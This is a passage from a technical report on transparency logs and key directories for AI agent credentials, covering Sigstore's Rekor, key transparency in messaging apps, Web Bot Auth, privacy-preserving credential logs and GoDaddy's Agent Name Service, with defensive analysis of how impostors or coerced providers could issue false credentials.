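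Rekor v2 lets a monitor download 256 entries at a time, which NVIDIA found about 100 times faster. At the old log's rate of growth, a day's entries would then take about half a day to read. One program could therefore keep up, but if it stopped for a day, it would need about another day to recover. NVIDIA says signing to the new log is a prerequisite for monitoring, but reports no results from a working monitor.

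NVIDIA's checking program accepts signatures from both the old log and the new one, because NVIDIA's earlier releases are in the old log. A thief with a stolen login token could therefore record a false signature in the old log, where NVIDIA could not keep up with the entries. NVIDIA could prevent this by rejecting signatures recorded in the old log after the switch to the new one. It could also monitor Fulcio's CT log, which would contain the thief's certificate whichever version of Rekor held the signature. Relying parties that check agent credentials should likewise accept receipts only from logs that the agents' owners can monitor.

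Sigstore has also offered a searchable copy of Rekor on Google's BigQuery database service since August 2025. The copy is convenient for research and for investigating a suspected theft, but like any outside monitor, it could be missing entries.

### rekor-monitor and its users

Sigstore's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, can check both Rekor and Fulcio's CT log. According to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, the program saves a checkpoint on each run and verifies on the next run that the log has only been added to since then. It also searches new entries for names, login providers, keys or workflow details that an identity owner has listed. The owner can run it on GitHub Actions, for example every hour, and receive the results by email or as a GitHub issue.

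The program reports every signature in the owner's name, including the legitimate ones. If a project releases software often, its owner might start ignoring these reports, as Cloudflare's customers did with their emails. The program doesn't compare signatures with release records, so the owner has to add that step. Running the monitor on GitHub is also a weakness for projects that log in through GitHub, because an intruder at GitHub could issue false tokens and suppress the alerts about them. Such a project should run at least one monitor outside GitHub.

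The security company Trail of Bits prepared rekor-monitor for production use with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) lists the improvements, including support for Rekor v2 and a ready-made workflow for anyone with a GitHub repository. A service that would alert subscribers without requiring them to run anything was still only a possible next step.

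There is little public evidence of who uses the program. Red Hat has integrated it with Trusted Artifact Signer, a product that lets companies run their own signing service, and describes using it to check that the log remains consistent. This doesn't show how many owners use the program to search for their own names. TanStack, whose packages are among the more popular on npm, was not monitoring its own releases in May 2026.

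Difficulty of use may be part of the reason. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub discussions about Sigstore and four similar systems from November 2021 to November 2025. Problems with command-line tools, setting rules and checking signatures were especially common. The researchers conclude that these systems spare developers from managing keys but make other tasks more complicated. The discussions come from people who reported a problem, so they cannot show how many others gave up or skipped the checks.

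### AI models and agent records

Developers already use Sigstore to sign AI models. In April 2025 the project released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool developed with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation. That July, NVIDIA introduced Sigstore-based signing in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. These signatures let users check who signed a model and whether anyone has changed it since. They do not identify agents, because thousands of agents with different owners can run the same model.

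*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) comes closer. It describes a directory where publishers post records about their agents, and recommends signing the records with Sigstore. Someone who looks up an agent can check that the signature came from the expected publisher and can require proof that the signature is in the log. However, the directory does not require signatures, so an impostor can post an unsigned record, which may fool anyone who doesn't insist on a signature. A signed record shows who published an agent's description, but the payment agent would still need a key that the record ties to that agent to check whether the agent asking for $50,000 is the one described.

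## Key transparency: exposing a provider forced to lie to one user

Key transparency is a way of running a directory of public keys so that its operator cannot give one person a false key without leaving evidence. Several messaging services use it because their directories are an obvious target for governments that want to read encrypted messages.

When someone starts an encrypted chat, their phone asks the messaging service for the other person's public key. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, point out that users rarely notice how much they trust the service to provide the right one. A service under a court order could send a journalist's phone a key created by the police instead of the source's key. The police could then read each message, re-encrypt it with the source's real key and pass it on. Users can compare keys in person,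 but they must repeat this whenever someone's key changes.

An issuer that publishes the current keys of its customers' agents is in the same position. Anyone able to coerce it could make it give one manufacturer a false key for the supplier's agent and give everyone else the genuine key.

### One place for each name

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed the basic design. A CT log lists certificates in order of arrival, but CONIKS arranges entries by name, so nobody has to read the whole directory to check one entry. Each name has an index, a string of bits that gives the path from the root of a Merkle tree to its entry, with 0 for left and 1 for right. If the supplier's index begins 0110, its entry can only lie along the path left, right, right, left. The supplier's software fetches the entry with an inclusion proof and checks that the keys are the supplier's. The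 provider can also prove that a name is absent by showing that its path leads to an empty position or to another name's entry.

The provider signs a new root at regular intervals, such as every hour, and includes a hash of the previous signed root. If it shows two users different roots, it can never show them the same root again without breaking the chain of hashes for at least one of them. Melara and colleagues estimated that with about four billion users, 1% of whom change keys each day, each user would download less than 20 kilobytes a day to check their own entry.

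Arranging entries by name creates a privacy problem. If the index were an ordinary hash of the name, an outsider could hash likely names and look for matching indexes in other people's proofs. CONIKS therefore computes the index with a function that requires the provider's private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Later systems use a similar function called a verifiable random function (VRF). An outsider has to ask the provider whether a name is in the directory, and the provider can limit the number of queries. The tree also hides the keys behind a commitment, which is a hash of the name, the keys and a random value. The provider reveals that value only to someone who looks up the name.

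The function must give exactly one index for each name. Otherwise the provider could place two entries for the supplier in the same tree and show the genuine one to the supplier and the false one to the manufacturer. Both would see the same root, so comparing checkpoints would not reveal the false entry.

A provider might also insert a false key, wait for the manufacturer to fetch it, and restore the genuine key before the supplier next looks. To catch this in CONIKS, the supplier's software has to check every root, including those published while it was offline. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), an IETF draft, gives each change of key a new version number and records every root of the directory in a second, chronological Merkle tree. For services without outside auditors, *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) also has anyone who looks up a very new key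 check later that the provider has not removed it.

### Who audits the directories

Meta (2023) announced key transparency for WhatsApp, with a public record of changes that anyone can verify. Cloudflare has audited the WhatsApp directory since September 2024 and publishes its results on a dashboard, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to*. Meta (2025) extended the system to Messenger, which Cloudflare also audits. The Messenger directory holds billions of keys, and Meta publishes a new version about every two minutes. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Lewi and Meunier, 2025) lists ProtonMail among the other services that have announced similar systems.

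Apple controls both the app and the service, so it could deploy gossip, which CT's designers never managed to do in browsers. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* says iPhones put log hashes in the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, and the receiving phones check that the hashes are consistent with what they have seen. Phones also verify parts of the log. But Apple acknowledged that only outside auditors can detect some faults, and it launched the system in 2023 with an internal auditor. It said it would share its plans for public auditing in 2024.

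Signal introduced its version of key transparency in August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains that the app regularly checks its user's own entry, but checks a contact's entry only when the user asks it to and it has the contact's phone number. Trail of Bits (2026) reports that the app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch, while Cloudflare's draws on a method from Meta's open-source library, so the two are unlikely to share a bug.

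Like witnesses, auditors sign only one consistent history and cannot tell a false key from a genuine one. They see VRF outputs and commitments instead of names and keys, so only the user's own device can spot the false key.

Signal's app accepts auditors' signatures up to seven days old. According to Trail of Bits, a malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for at most a week before users saw warnings. A payment agent about to release $50,000 would need signatures only minutes old.

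### A provider under orders

Suppose a court orders a provider to replace one customer's key and keep the order secret. If the provider puts the false key in the directory that everyone sees, the customer's software detects it and raises an alert. The secrecy order does not prevent this, because nobody at the provider has to disclose anything.

The alert shows that the key changed, but not why. Melara and colleagues note that users have no technical way to tell a coerced provider from a malicious one. The provider may not admit that anything is wrong. Customers often ask for new keys after losing devices, so the provider can claim that the customer requested the change, and only the customer knows for certain that this is untrue.

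CONIKS offers a stricter setting in which the old key must sign any new one. Other users' software then rejects a key the provider made up, but a customer who loses the old key also loses the name. A company could reduce this risk by keeping a backed-up company key offline and using it to sign its agents' keys. Similarly, in Apple's system, each user's devices sign their own keys with a shared account key, which is stored so that Apple cannot read it.

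The provider could instead show the false key only to the target, which requires a split view. In most of these systems the provider also runs the log, so a single order covers both, and the auditors are the only obstacle. Signal requires all three signatures, so every auditor would have to sign the false directory. But Signal, Cloudflare, Trail of Bits and Meta are all based in the United States, so one government could send orders to all of them. If an auditor were in another country, that government would have to seek foreign help or break into the auditor's systems. Either would take time and involve more people who might refuse or leak the order.

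An auditor that refuses to sign a false directory but is not allowed to say why can stop signing. Signal's app would then tell users that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", but it also shows this message for harmless reasons, and most people would probably ignore it. A payment agent could instead hold large transfers whenever signatures are missing, whatever the cause.

McMillion describes a check that does not depend on auditors, in which a user fetches the latest checkpoint over an anonymous connection and compares it with the one they received under their own name. A provider that cannot tell who is asking will probably show the wrong version eventually. A supplier could run this check every few minutes from rented servers.

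Key transparency may help a provider resist an order. Melara and colleagues suggest that a provider could argue in a US court that complying would create public evidence and damage its reputation, though they say legal experts disagree about such arguments. They also concede that the system cannot deter a provider willing to attack its users openly, only expose it.

A government could also bypass the directory. The provider usually writes the app that checks the user's entry, so a court could order the provider to send the target a modified version that raises no alert. CONIKS does not protect users whose devices or software an attacker controls. A supplier should therefore get its monitoring software from someone other than its credential issuer.

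McMillion warns that software is less able to detect a split view if it loses its saved records. Phones mostly keep theirs, but many agents start afresh for each task, so a company should keep checkpoints in a central store that all its agents consult. It could also follow McMillion's suggestion of not relying on very recent keys. If payment agents refused keys less than a day old for large transfers, suppliers would have a day to object. Credentials that last an hour would always be too new, so the directory would have to hold the supplier's long-lived company key, which would sign the hourly ones.

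### Web Bot Auth: key directories without a log

Web Bot Auth is a proposed IETF standard for agents that sign their requests to websites. In the September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), each request includes a web address where the agent's owner publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. Nobody vets the agent. The address is its identity, and whoever controls the address decides which keys belong to it. To change keys, the owner publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one, without involving a third party.

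The draft has no section on logging these changes. A hosting company that received an order, or an intruder in its systems, could add a key to the supplier's page, show it only to the manufacturer and remove it an hour later. CT would not expose this, because the page would still use its genuine web certificate. The manufacturer might keep a copy of the false key but could not prove to others where it came from, because an encrypted web connection leaves no signature they could check.

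*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, July 2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, comes closer to a solution. It covers companies that publish keys for many small agent owners and recommends that they keep an append-only, auditable log of changes so that owners can detect unauthorised keys afterwards. But it does not require the log or tell websites to reject keys that are missing from it, so a host could leave a false key out of the log and websites would still accept it.

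Singh also proposes that owners periodically sign statements linking their keys to their address. These would help show that a host had removed a genuine key, but they would be less useful against an added key, because the attacker could sign an equally valid statement with the added key.

Even after the supplier gets a false key removed, websites that saved a copy of the page will keep accepting the key. In the example in earlier drafts, a saved copy lasts about a day. Singh considers that too long for shared directories and uses 300 seconds instead.

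Key transparency would fit Web Bot Auth fairly well. The web address would be the name in the directory, and the agent could send an inclusion proof and a countersigned checkpoint with its request. The directory would need a new entry only when an owner changed keys, so it would grow far more slowly than a log of hourly credentials.

### What agent names reveal

Singh recommends giving each owner a separate subdomain of the host's domain, so that one badly behaved agent does not damage the reputation of the others. This puts the owner's label in public DNS, and also in the CT logs if the host gets a web certificate for each subdomain.

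Competitors can learn from a name such as "acme-oslo-purchasing" that Acme buys through an agent in Oslo, and the name's first appearance may reveal a new office before Acme announces it. A full list of names would show which tasks Acme has automated.

Singh suggests that hosts allow pseudonymous labels and disclose an owner's verified details separately. A directory that uses verifiable random functions (VRFs) hides the names from everyone who does not already know them. According to McMillion, auditors still learn how many changes occur and roughly when, but the operator can add fake entries to keep the apparent rate of change constant.

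The name of a sole trader's agent may also be personal data, which the law can require an operator to delete. The operator can comply even though the log is append-only, because the log holds only a commitment. The operator deletes the owner's details and the random value needed to open the commitment. The proofs still work, and nobody can recover the details from what remains.

### Credentials that cannot be published

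A key directory suits keys that anyone who knows a name may look up. Some credentials are too private for that, such as those stating a person's identity or how much an agent may spend. *Credential Issuance Transparency* (Fasllija, Heher and More, 2024) describes a design from Graz University of Technology for logging such credentials without revealing what they contain or whom they concern. Fasllija explains the same design in *Design Considerations of Ex-post TETs for Credential Transparency*, a report for A-SIT, Austria's Secure Information Technology Center.

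The design assumes that the subject of a credential shares a secret identifier with the issuer. A relying party sees only a pseudonym, which is a hash of its own name and the secret identifier. It can recognise the subject on a later visit, but it cannot compare pseudonyms with another relying party to find customers they have in common. For the supplier's agent, the process would work as follows:

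1. The issuer signs the credential and picks a random number.
2. It sends the log an entry with three values, namely the random number, a hash of that number joined to the supplier's secret identifier, and a hash of the credential.
3. The log adds the entry and returns an inclusion proof, which the issuer passes on with the credential.
4. The agent shows the payment agent the credential, the log entry and the inclusion proof. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that the log entry and the pseudonym contain the same identifier.
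5. The payment agent checks both proofs and confirms that the credential matches the hash in the entry.
6. The supplier's monitor downloads every new entry, joins each random number to the supplier's identifier and hashes the result. If this equals the second value, the entry concerns the supplier. If the third value does not match any credential the supplier requested, the credential is rogue.

The zero-knowledge proof stops a corrupt issuer from logging the rogue credential under an invented identifier, where the supplier's search would miss it. The scheme the researchers tested needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept its secret values could forge proofs. Relying parties would therefore have to trust whoever ran the setup.

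Outsiders see three values that look random. They can count the entries and see when each one arrived, but cannot tell whether two entries concern the same company. This privacy depends on the identifier being long and random. If the issuer used the supplier's company registration number instead, a competitor could run the supplier's search and find all of the supplier's entries. Two relying parties that receive the same credential can also link it, because both see the same log entry.

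### What the private log costs

Each entry takes 96 bytes, whereas the researchers cite an average of 5.93 kilobytes for a CT entry. At about 7.8 million entries a day, a rate taken from a study of CT, a subject would download 746 megabytes a day instead of 44 gigabytes. An ordinary computer can test more than three million entries a second, so searching a day's entries takes a few seconds.

Creating the zero-knowledge proof on an office laptop took 1.4 seconds with the standard SHA-256 hash function and 0.03 seconds with a hash function designed for such proofs. Checking it took at most two milliseconds. The holder can prepare the proof in advance, but needs a new one for each credential and relying party.

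These figures are for one person with one identifier. A company that gave each of its 10,000 agents a separate identifier would have to test every entry 10,000 times, which would take about seven hours a day at the same speed. A single identifier for the whole company would cut this to seconds. Hourly credentials are harder to accommodate. If 1,000 companies of that size each obtained 480,000 credentials a day, the log would grow by 46 gigabytes a day, slightly more than the CT volume that the researchers considered practical only for a well-supported enterprise.

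The researchers describe two ways to reduce the work. The first is to split the log by making the first few bits of each identifier public. Four bits would give 16 smaller logs. Each subject would read only one of them, but would be hidden among a sixteenth as many subjects. The second is to log a hash of the identifier, which the subject can give to a monitoring company without revealing the identifier. Creating the zero-knowledge proof then takes about 50% longer, and the company would learn how many credentials the subject has and when it obtained them.

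### When only the subject can spot a false entry

Cloudflare's own monitoring missed Fina's certificates, but strangers found them because anyone could read the CT logs. In a private log, the certificates would probably have gone unnoticed because their entries would have looked like any others. Key transparency has the same drawback, although checking one directory entry takes far less work than searching a log.

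The supplier also learns less from a private log than from a public one. It finds only the hash of the rogue credential, not the impostor's key, the permissions or the name of the intended victim. It can ask the issuer for the credential, but an issuer under orders may refuse or claim that the supplier requested it. The supplier can still send the hash to its customers, whose payment agents already hash every credential they receive and could reject any match.

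Even a careful subject would miss some rogue credentials. The design works only if the relying party uses the pseudonym. Suppose a marketplace asks an agent to prove that it may spend up to $50,000, but not to say whom it represents. A corrupt issuer could create a credential for a company that does not exist and log it correctly. No real company would find the entry, and the marketplace would accept the credential. A payment agent should therefore insist on a pseudonym even when it does not need the other party's name.

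A log of issuance doesn't reveal misuse of genuine credentials. For that, Fasllija and colleagues point to a separate system by Chase and others, designed for services that hold credentials on a user's behalf. The service has to log each use of a credential, and the user can check the full list later. This could suit companies whose agents run on someone else's platform, because the platform often holds the agents' keys.

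Some agents need less secrecy than this. A large company's customers already know it exists, so its issuer could log the company's name openly and hide only the agent's name, permissions and spending limit. Researchers and customers could then notice if an unfamiliar issuer began signing credentials for that company. Competitors could still count the company's credentials, so it would have to decide whether the extra scrutiny was worth that exposure.

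## GoDaddy's Agent Name Service: a working log of agent registrations

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an AI agent's credential to a domain name and records each registration in a public log. GoDaddy, a US company that sells domain names and certificates, developed much of it. Courtney's *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport* dates the first production version to 31 October 2025. ANS logs credentials made for AI agents, unlike CT, Sigstore and key transparency, which protect websites, software and messages. But relying parties can accept ANS credentials without checking the log, and GoDaddy runs both the issuer and the log.

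*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes the protocol. It opens with the example of a payment agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The IETF has not adopted the draft. The latest version, 01, is dated 13 April 2026 and expired on 15 October. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on the specification in November.

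### From domain check to log entry

An agent's ANS name combines a version number with a domain name, as in ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, the draft's sample name for a customer support agent at a company called Acme. The draft divides the issuer's work between a registration authority, which vets the application, and a private CA, which signs the agent's credential when the registration authority asks. Acme would register version 1.5.0 as follows:

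1. The platform that hosts Acme's agent creates the agent's keys. It sends the registration authority the agent's name and network address, with a signing request.
2. The registration authority checks that Acme controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a random value in the domain's DNS records.
3. A public CA issues a server certificate for support.example.com, unless Acme already has one. The private CA issues an identity certificate for the full ANS name, including the version.
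4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log, which adds it.
5. The registration authority gives Acme the certificates and the text of several DNS records.
6. Acme publishes these records. They tell other agents how to reach the agent, where to find its log entry, and which fingerprint (a hash of the whole certificate) its server certificate should have.

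Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry. The server certificate can stay the same because it names only the domain. The identity certificate shows which version Acme declared, but nobody compares that number with the code the agent is running. Courtney and colleagues list this check as future work.

GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* gives the steps in a different order, with the log entry last, after the owner has received the certificates. If the service works that way, an applicant who stopped before the last step could hold a valid identity certificate that is not in the log.

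The process is shorter for domains that GoDaddy manages. *Discover Verified AI Agents* explains that GoDaddy checks ownership of these domains against its customer accounts, and GoDaddy's developer guide adds that the company publishes the DNS records automatically. An attacker who took over Acme's GoDaddy account could therefore probably register an agent without breaking into any of Acme's own computers.

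The domain check would not stop the attack in the draft's opening example, in which the attacker registers a domain that looks like the supplier's and gets a valid web certificate for it. The attacker controls that domain, so they could also register an agent there, and the log entry would be accurate. An owner can add a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company, but ANS does not require one.

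### Identity certificates and the web's logs

A monitor that reads the CT logs can find Acme's server certificate but not its identity certificate. The identity certificate holds the ANS name in a URI field, as an address beginning with "ans://". Industry rules forbid publicly trusted CAs from putting URIs in server certificates, so only a private CA can issue the identity certificate. CT logs accept certificates only from CAs they recognise, and browsers require SCTs only for publicly trusted certificates.

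The industry's limits on certificate lifetimes don't apply either. The registration in the draft's example lasts seven months, which would give a thief far longer to use a stolen key than the hourly credentials discussed earlier do.

The ANS log is therefore the only public record of identity certificates, and it depends on the registration authority to submit them. Unlike most web certificates, an ANS identity certificate contains no log receipt. The log entry includes the finished certificate's fingerprint, so the private CA has to sign the certificate before the log can record it. ANS has no equivalent of the precertificate. An intruder at the registration authority could have a certificate signed without logging it.

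### Receipts and the three levels of checking

ANS bases its log receipts on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF design for logs of signed statements about products of any kind. When someone submits a signed statement, the log records it and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. In ANS, the owner can attach this receipt to the agent's Trust Card, an optional signed file that describes the agent. A relying party that already has the log's public key can check the receipt without contacting the log.

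This is stronger than an SCT, which is only a promise that the log will add the entry. It should also add little delay, because Courtney and colleagues want the log to add a typical entry in under half a second. Their draft requires logs to follow the SCITT design but lists formal compliance as future work.

A receipt does not show whether a registration is still valid. If Acme revokes version 1.5.0, the log adds an entry for the revocation, but the old receipt still passes verification. The relying party has to check either the agent's current status in the log or the private CA's list of revoked certificates, which should include the revocation within five minutes.

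The draft defines three levels of checking, and only Gold involves the log.

| Level | What the relying party checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate's signature, name and dates | Any false certificate from a trusted CA |
| Silver | Also the server certificate's fingerprint in the domain's DNS | A false fingerprint planted in the DNS |
| Gold | Also the log entry | A false entry that the log has accepted |

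Silver requires DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects DNS records from tampering. If Acme's domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the relying party must ignore the fingerprint and use only ordinary certificate checks. The registration authority warns owners whose domains lack DNSSEC but still registers their agents, so a Silver check may be no better than a Bronze one.

These names describe what a relying party has checked, so two relying parties may reach different levels for the same agent. Courtney's earlier article used the same names for badges that show how thoroughly the issuer has verified an agent's owner. A company that told its payment agent to accept only "Gold" agents might therefore accept an agent whose owner was well vetted without checking the log.

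The Gold check also protects only the calling agent. When two ANS agents connect, the caller compares the other agent's server certificate with the log, but the answering agent checks the caller's identity certificate only against the private CA. If an impostor obtains a false certificate from that CA and calls a payment agent, a payment agent that follows these steps exactly will accept it without looking at the log. Its developer could add a log lookup, since the certificate contains the name and version to search for, but the draft's connection procedure does not include one.

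### When the log does not answer

Under the draft, a caller that has no receipt and can't reach the log should fall back to the Bronze and Silver checks and record the downgrade. An attacker who can block the caller's traffic can exploit this. Suppose a payment agent tries to call the supplier's agent, but an attacker with a false server certificate intercepts the connection. The attacker offers no Trust Card, which is optional, and blocks every request to the log. If the supplier's domain has no DNSSEC, only the certificate check is left, and the false certificate passes it. The payment agent records that it could not reach the log and sends the $50,000.

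Without the fallback, a log outage would stop every connection to an agent that had not attached a receipt. The fallback is needed because the draft sets a 99.9% availability target for the registration authority and the integrity monitor but none for the log.

Browsers avoid this dilemma because the SCTs arrive with the certificate, so a missing SCT can't be due to an outage. Payment agents could likewise require an attached receipt, at least for large transfers. The draft allows this because it lets relying parties choose a level of checking that suits the risk.

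### A breached registration server

Suppose an intruder takes over one of the registration authority's servers. The intruder wants to pose as Acme's support agent and get a customer's payment agent to send a refund to a new account. They create a key pair and make the server request an identity certificate for version 1.6.0 of support.example.com, a version Acme never released. The server reports that the domain check succeeded, although nobody ran it. The private CA relies on the registration authority for that check, so it signs the certificate.

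The intruder can now use the certificate without logging it. Any payment agent that answers calls in the way the draft describes will accept it, and the log will have no entry for Acme to find.

If the customer's payment agent does check the log, the intruder has to register version 1.6.0 there. The server signs the registration with its own key. The log recognises the key and adds the entry within seconds, so the intruder gets a genuine receipt even though the entry falsely reports a domain check. The entry also contains the new version number, the certificates' fingerprints and an identifier for the server.

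Each registration also contains a ProviderID, a code that identifies whoever controls the domain. If a new version arrives with a different ProviderID, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration. This rule prevents a company that sells its domain from keeping working credentials for it. But an intruder who used a new ProviderID would cause the registration authority to revoke Acme's genuine version 1.5.0, and customers would reject the real agent while accepting the impostor. An intruder who only wanted to cause disruption could do this to thousands of companies.

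A careful intruder would copy Acme's ProviderID from one of Acme's earlier log entries. The registration would then look like a routine software update, and both versions would remain active. A false renewal would be even harder to notice because it keeps the same version number and changes no DNS records. The only sign would be an unfamiliar fingerprint in the log.

ANS could prevent much of this by requiring owners to sign each new version's registration with the old version's key, as in the stricter setting of CONIKS. The private CA or the log would have to enforce the rule, because the intruder controls the registration server. Owners who had lost their keys would need another way to register, perhaps with a waiting period during which the log showed the pending change.

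### What Acme sees, and when

ANS includes an integrity monitor, which compares each agent's DNS records and Trust Card with the log's record of what they should be. It can detect tampering that happens after an honest registration. In the draft's sample report, the monitor finds a DNS record that points to a malicious website instead of Acme's.

The false version 1.6.0 is harder for the monitor to catch because the log entry itself is wrong. If GoDaddy manages Acme's DNS, the breached server may be able to have matching records published automatically. The DNS would then agree with the log, and the monitor would report nothing. If Acme manages its own DNS, the server can't add the records, and the monitor should find them missing. The draft gives the monitor up to 24 hours to detect DNS changes.

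Automatic DNS records could also divert calls meant for Acme. Agents that look up support.example.com are supposed to choose the highest version listed, which is now 1.6.0. The record for that version gives the address of a file describing how to use the agent, and the intruder could supply that file.

| Time after the false registration | What happens | What Acme can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The log adds version 1.6.0 | A version it never released, if it reads new log entries |
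| About 5 minutes | If the ProviderID changed, Acme's own certificate is on the revocation list | Customers reject its agent |
| Up to 24 hours | The integrity monitor checks Acme's DNS | A report of missing records, if Acme manages its own DNS |
| 24 to 72 hours | GoDaddy revokes the older version | Its agent stops working |

The last row reflects Courtney's account of GoDaddy's service, which revokes an old version one to three days after a new one replaces it. The draft sets no such deadline, so a careful intruder might keep using version 1.6.0 until it expired, unless Acme read the log.

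Version numbers should make false entries easier to recognise than they are on the web. Acme's release system has a record of the versions it has published, so a simple program could flag 1.6.0 within seconds, perhaps before a refund had cleared. Comparing fingerprints is harder because Acme can't compute a genuine certificate's fingerprint until it receives the certificate, and in the draft it receives the certificate after the log has recorded it. The same order of events caused Cloudflare's false alarms.

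Acme would also have to search the log for more than its own domain, because the breached server could register an agent under an unrelated domain and attach Acme's LEI, which is public. A monitor that searched only for support.example.com would miss the entry. Relying parties that identify companies by LEI would accept the agent as Acme's, and a service that scores agents' reputations might credit it with Acme's good record.

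### Server identifiers, DNS permissions and quorums

Once someone has discovered the breach, investigators can use the server identifier in each log entry to list everything the breached server registered, which they could not do at DigiNotar. They can then revoke those registrations without affecting agents that other servers handled. But the list would not include certificates that the intruder obtained and never logged. The private CA's own records might reveal those, especially if another organisation ran the CA, which the draft permits but does not require.

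Courtney and colleagues also bar the registration authority from changing the DNS record that holds the server certificate's fingerprint. An intruder who obtained a false server certificate could not make it pass the Silver check, as long as Acme's domain uses DNSSEC. This restriction does not stop an impostor who calls a payment agent, because the caller presents an identity certificate instead.

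The owner can put the fingerprint of the identity certificate in a separate DNS record that it manages. If the payment agent looked up this record, it would find the fingerprint of Acme's genuine certificate and reject the intruder's. This check would work even if the registration authority, the private CA and the log had all failed, as long as the intruder could not change Acme's DNS. It is arguably the draft's best protection against this attack, but none of the three levels includes it.

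The separation is weaker for customers who buy everything from GoDaddy. The company lists the server certificate's fingerprint among the DNS records it sets up for agents, so at least one of its systems must be able to write that record. An intruder who controls only the registration server might not reach that system, but a court order to GoDaddy would cover both systems.

The third safeguard bars the registration authority from acting on a report from a single monitor. The authority must wait for a quorum of monitors to agree, each with cryptographic evidence, and then check the problem itself. If it confirms the problem, it adds a suppression entry to the log, and directories stop listing the agent. Suppression is reversible, unlike revocation. These rules prevent a dishonest monitor from taking a competitor's agents offline.

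They are less useful when the registration authority is at fault, because the authority decides whether reports about its own registrations are correct. It does this by comparing the evidence with the log, but if its server was breached, the log contains the false entry that the server wrote. The draft also does not say how many monitors make a quorum, and GoDaddy's page mentions only one monitor.

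Acme cannot appeal to anyone above the registration authority. On the web, browser makers can remove a CA that misbehaves, and Courtney and colleagues hope that a standards body will one day play a similar role for ANS. Until then, a relying party's main option is to stop trusting the private CA, which would mean rejecting every agent the CA has certified.

### Checkpoints on a public ledger

The draft's main protection against a dishonest log operator is HCS-27, a proposal to publish the log's checkpoints on Hedera, a public ledger that no single log operator controls. Hedera gives each message a timestamp and a fixed place in a sequence. Snitker's *HCS-27 Standard* specifies that each message contains the size and root of the log's tree, along with those of the previous checkpoint. The entries and proofs stay with the log, partly because a Hedera message can hold only 1,024 bytes.

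In Snitker's example, one checkpoint covers 120,000 entries and the next covers 123,456. If the log operator later removed one of the first 120,000 entries, the altered list would no longer match the root on the ledger. The operator could not backdate an entry either, because the ledger shows when each root first appeared.

Courtney and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to compromise both the log's signing key and the ledger to forge an entry with a credible timestamp. That is true of a backdated entry, but the false version 1.6.0 is new, so the log would include it in the next checkpoint and the ledger would correctly record when it appeared.

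The ledger could also help against split views, since everyone can read the same sequence of checkpoints. But it cannot replace a witness, because it stores whatever the publisher sends, and readers have to reject bad messages themselves. Snitker warns that a publisher could run two conflicting sequences and advises auditors to settle on one. A publisher could also post checkpoints late or withhold the proofs that link them.

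Relying parties don't have to consult the ledger, even for a Gold check. A payment agent that consults it would sometimes have to wait for the next checkpoint, for up to five minutes at the interval Snitker gives as an example. That delay would be reasonable for a $50,000 transfer to a newly registered agent.

GoDaddy made the proposal with HOL (Hashgraph Online), which develops standards for Hedera. HCS-27 is still a draft, and GoDaddy's page about its running service does not mention the ledger.

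### One company as issuer and log operator

Courtney and colleagues argue that if an attacker compromises one part of ANS, the other parts can detect it. They concede that detection can fail if the operators of the registration authority and the log collude. They also warn that one organisation may run both, in which case nobody independent checks its entries.

GoDaddy runs the registration authority and the log, issues public server certificates and, for many customers, also manages the domain and its DNS. A government that wanted a false credential would need to coerce only one company. Web certificates need SCTs from two log operators, but an ANS registration goes into a single log.

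The draft's other remedy is federation, in which an agent registers with one organisation and another logs the registration. An attacker would at least have to compromise both. But a network of several registration authorities is still future work.

GoDaddy says it keeps the log's signing key in Amazon's key management service, which uses hardware security modules and records each use of the key. As at DigiNotar, an intruder who controls the log's server may still be able to request signatures, although Amazon's records might later show what happened.

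Relying parties also need an authentic copy of the log's public key. The draft has them download it from the log, and HOL's *HCS-27*, which defines the format of the proofs, leaves key distribution to others. Browser makers approve CT logs and distribute the logs' keys with the browser. An agent that starts fresh for each task and downloads the key every time has no comparable protection, so an attacker who could impersonate the log's server might give it a false key.

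### Reading the whole log

To find a false registration, Acme needs to see entries it does not already know about. The draft requires every log to answer six requests. Anyone can ask for the registration with a particular identifier, its history, the latest checkpoint, earlier checkpoints, the format of the entries, or the log's public keys. None of these requests returns every entry or searches by domain name. Each version is a new registration with its own identifier, so Acme could look up the false version 1.6.0 only if it already knew that identifier.

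Monitors therefore have to rely on the event stream, a feed of new entries meant mainly for companies that build directories of agents. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who compromised the stream could hold back or delay entries but not forge them.

A subscriber that had collected the stream's entries since the log began, exactly as the log recorded them, could detect omissions by rebuilding the Merkle tree and comparing its root with the latest checkpoint. If the checkpoint covered 123,456 entries and the subscriber had only 123,455, it would know that an entry was missing, but not which company the entry concerned. A monitor that started later would first need all the old entries, which the draft does not require the stream to supply.

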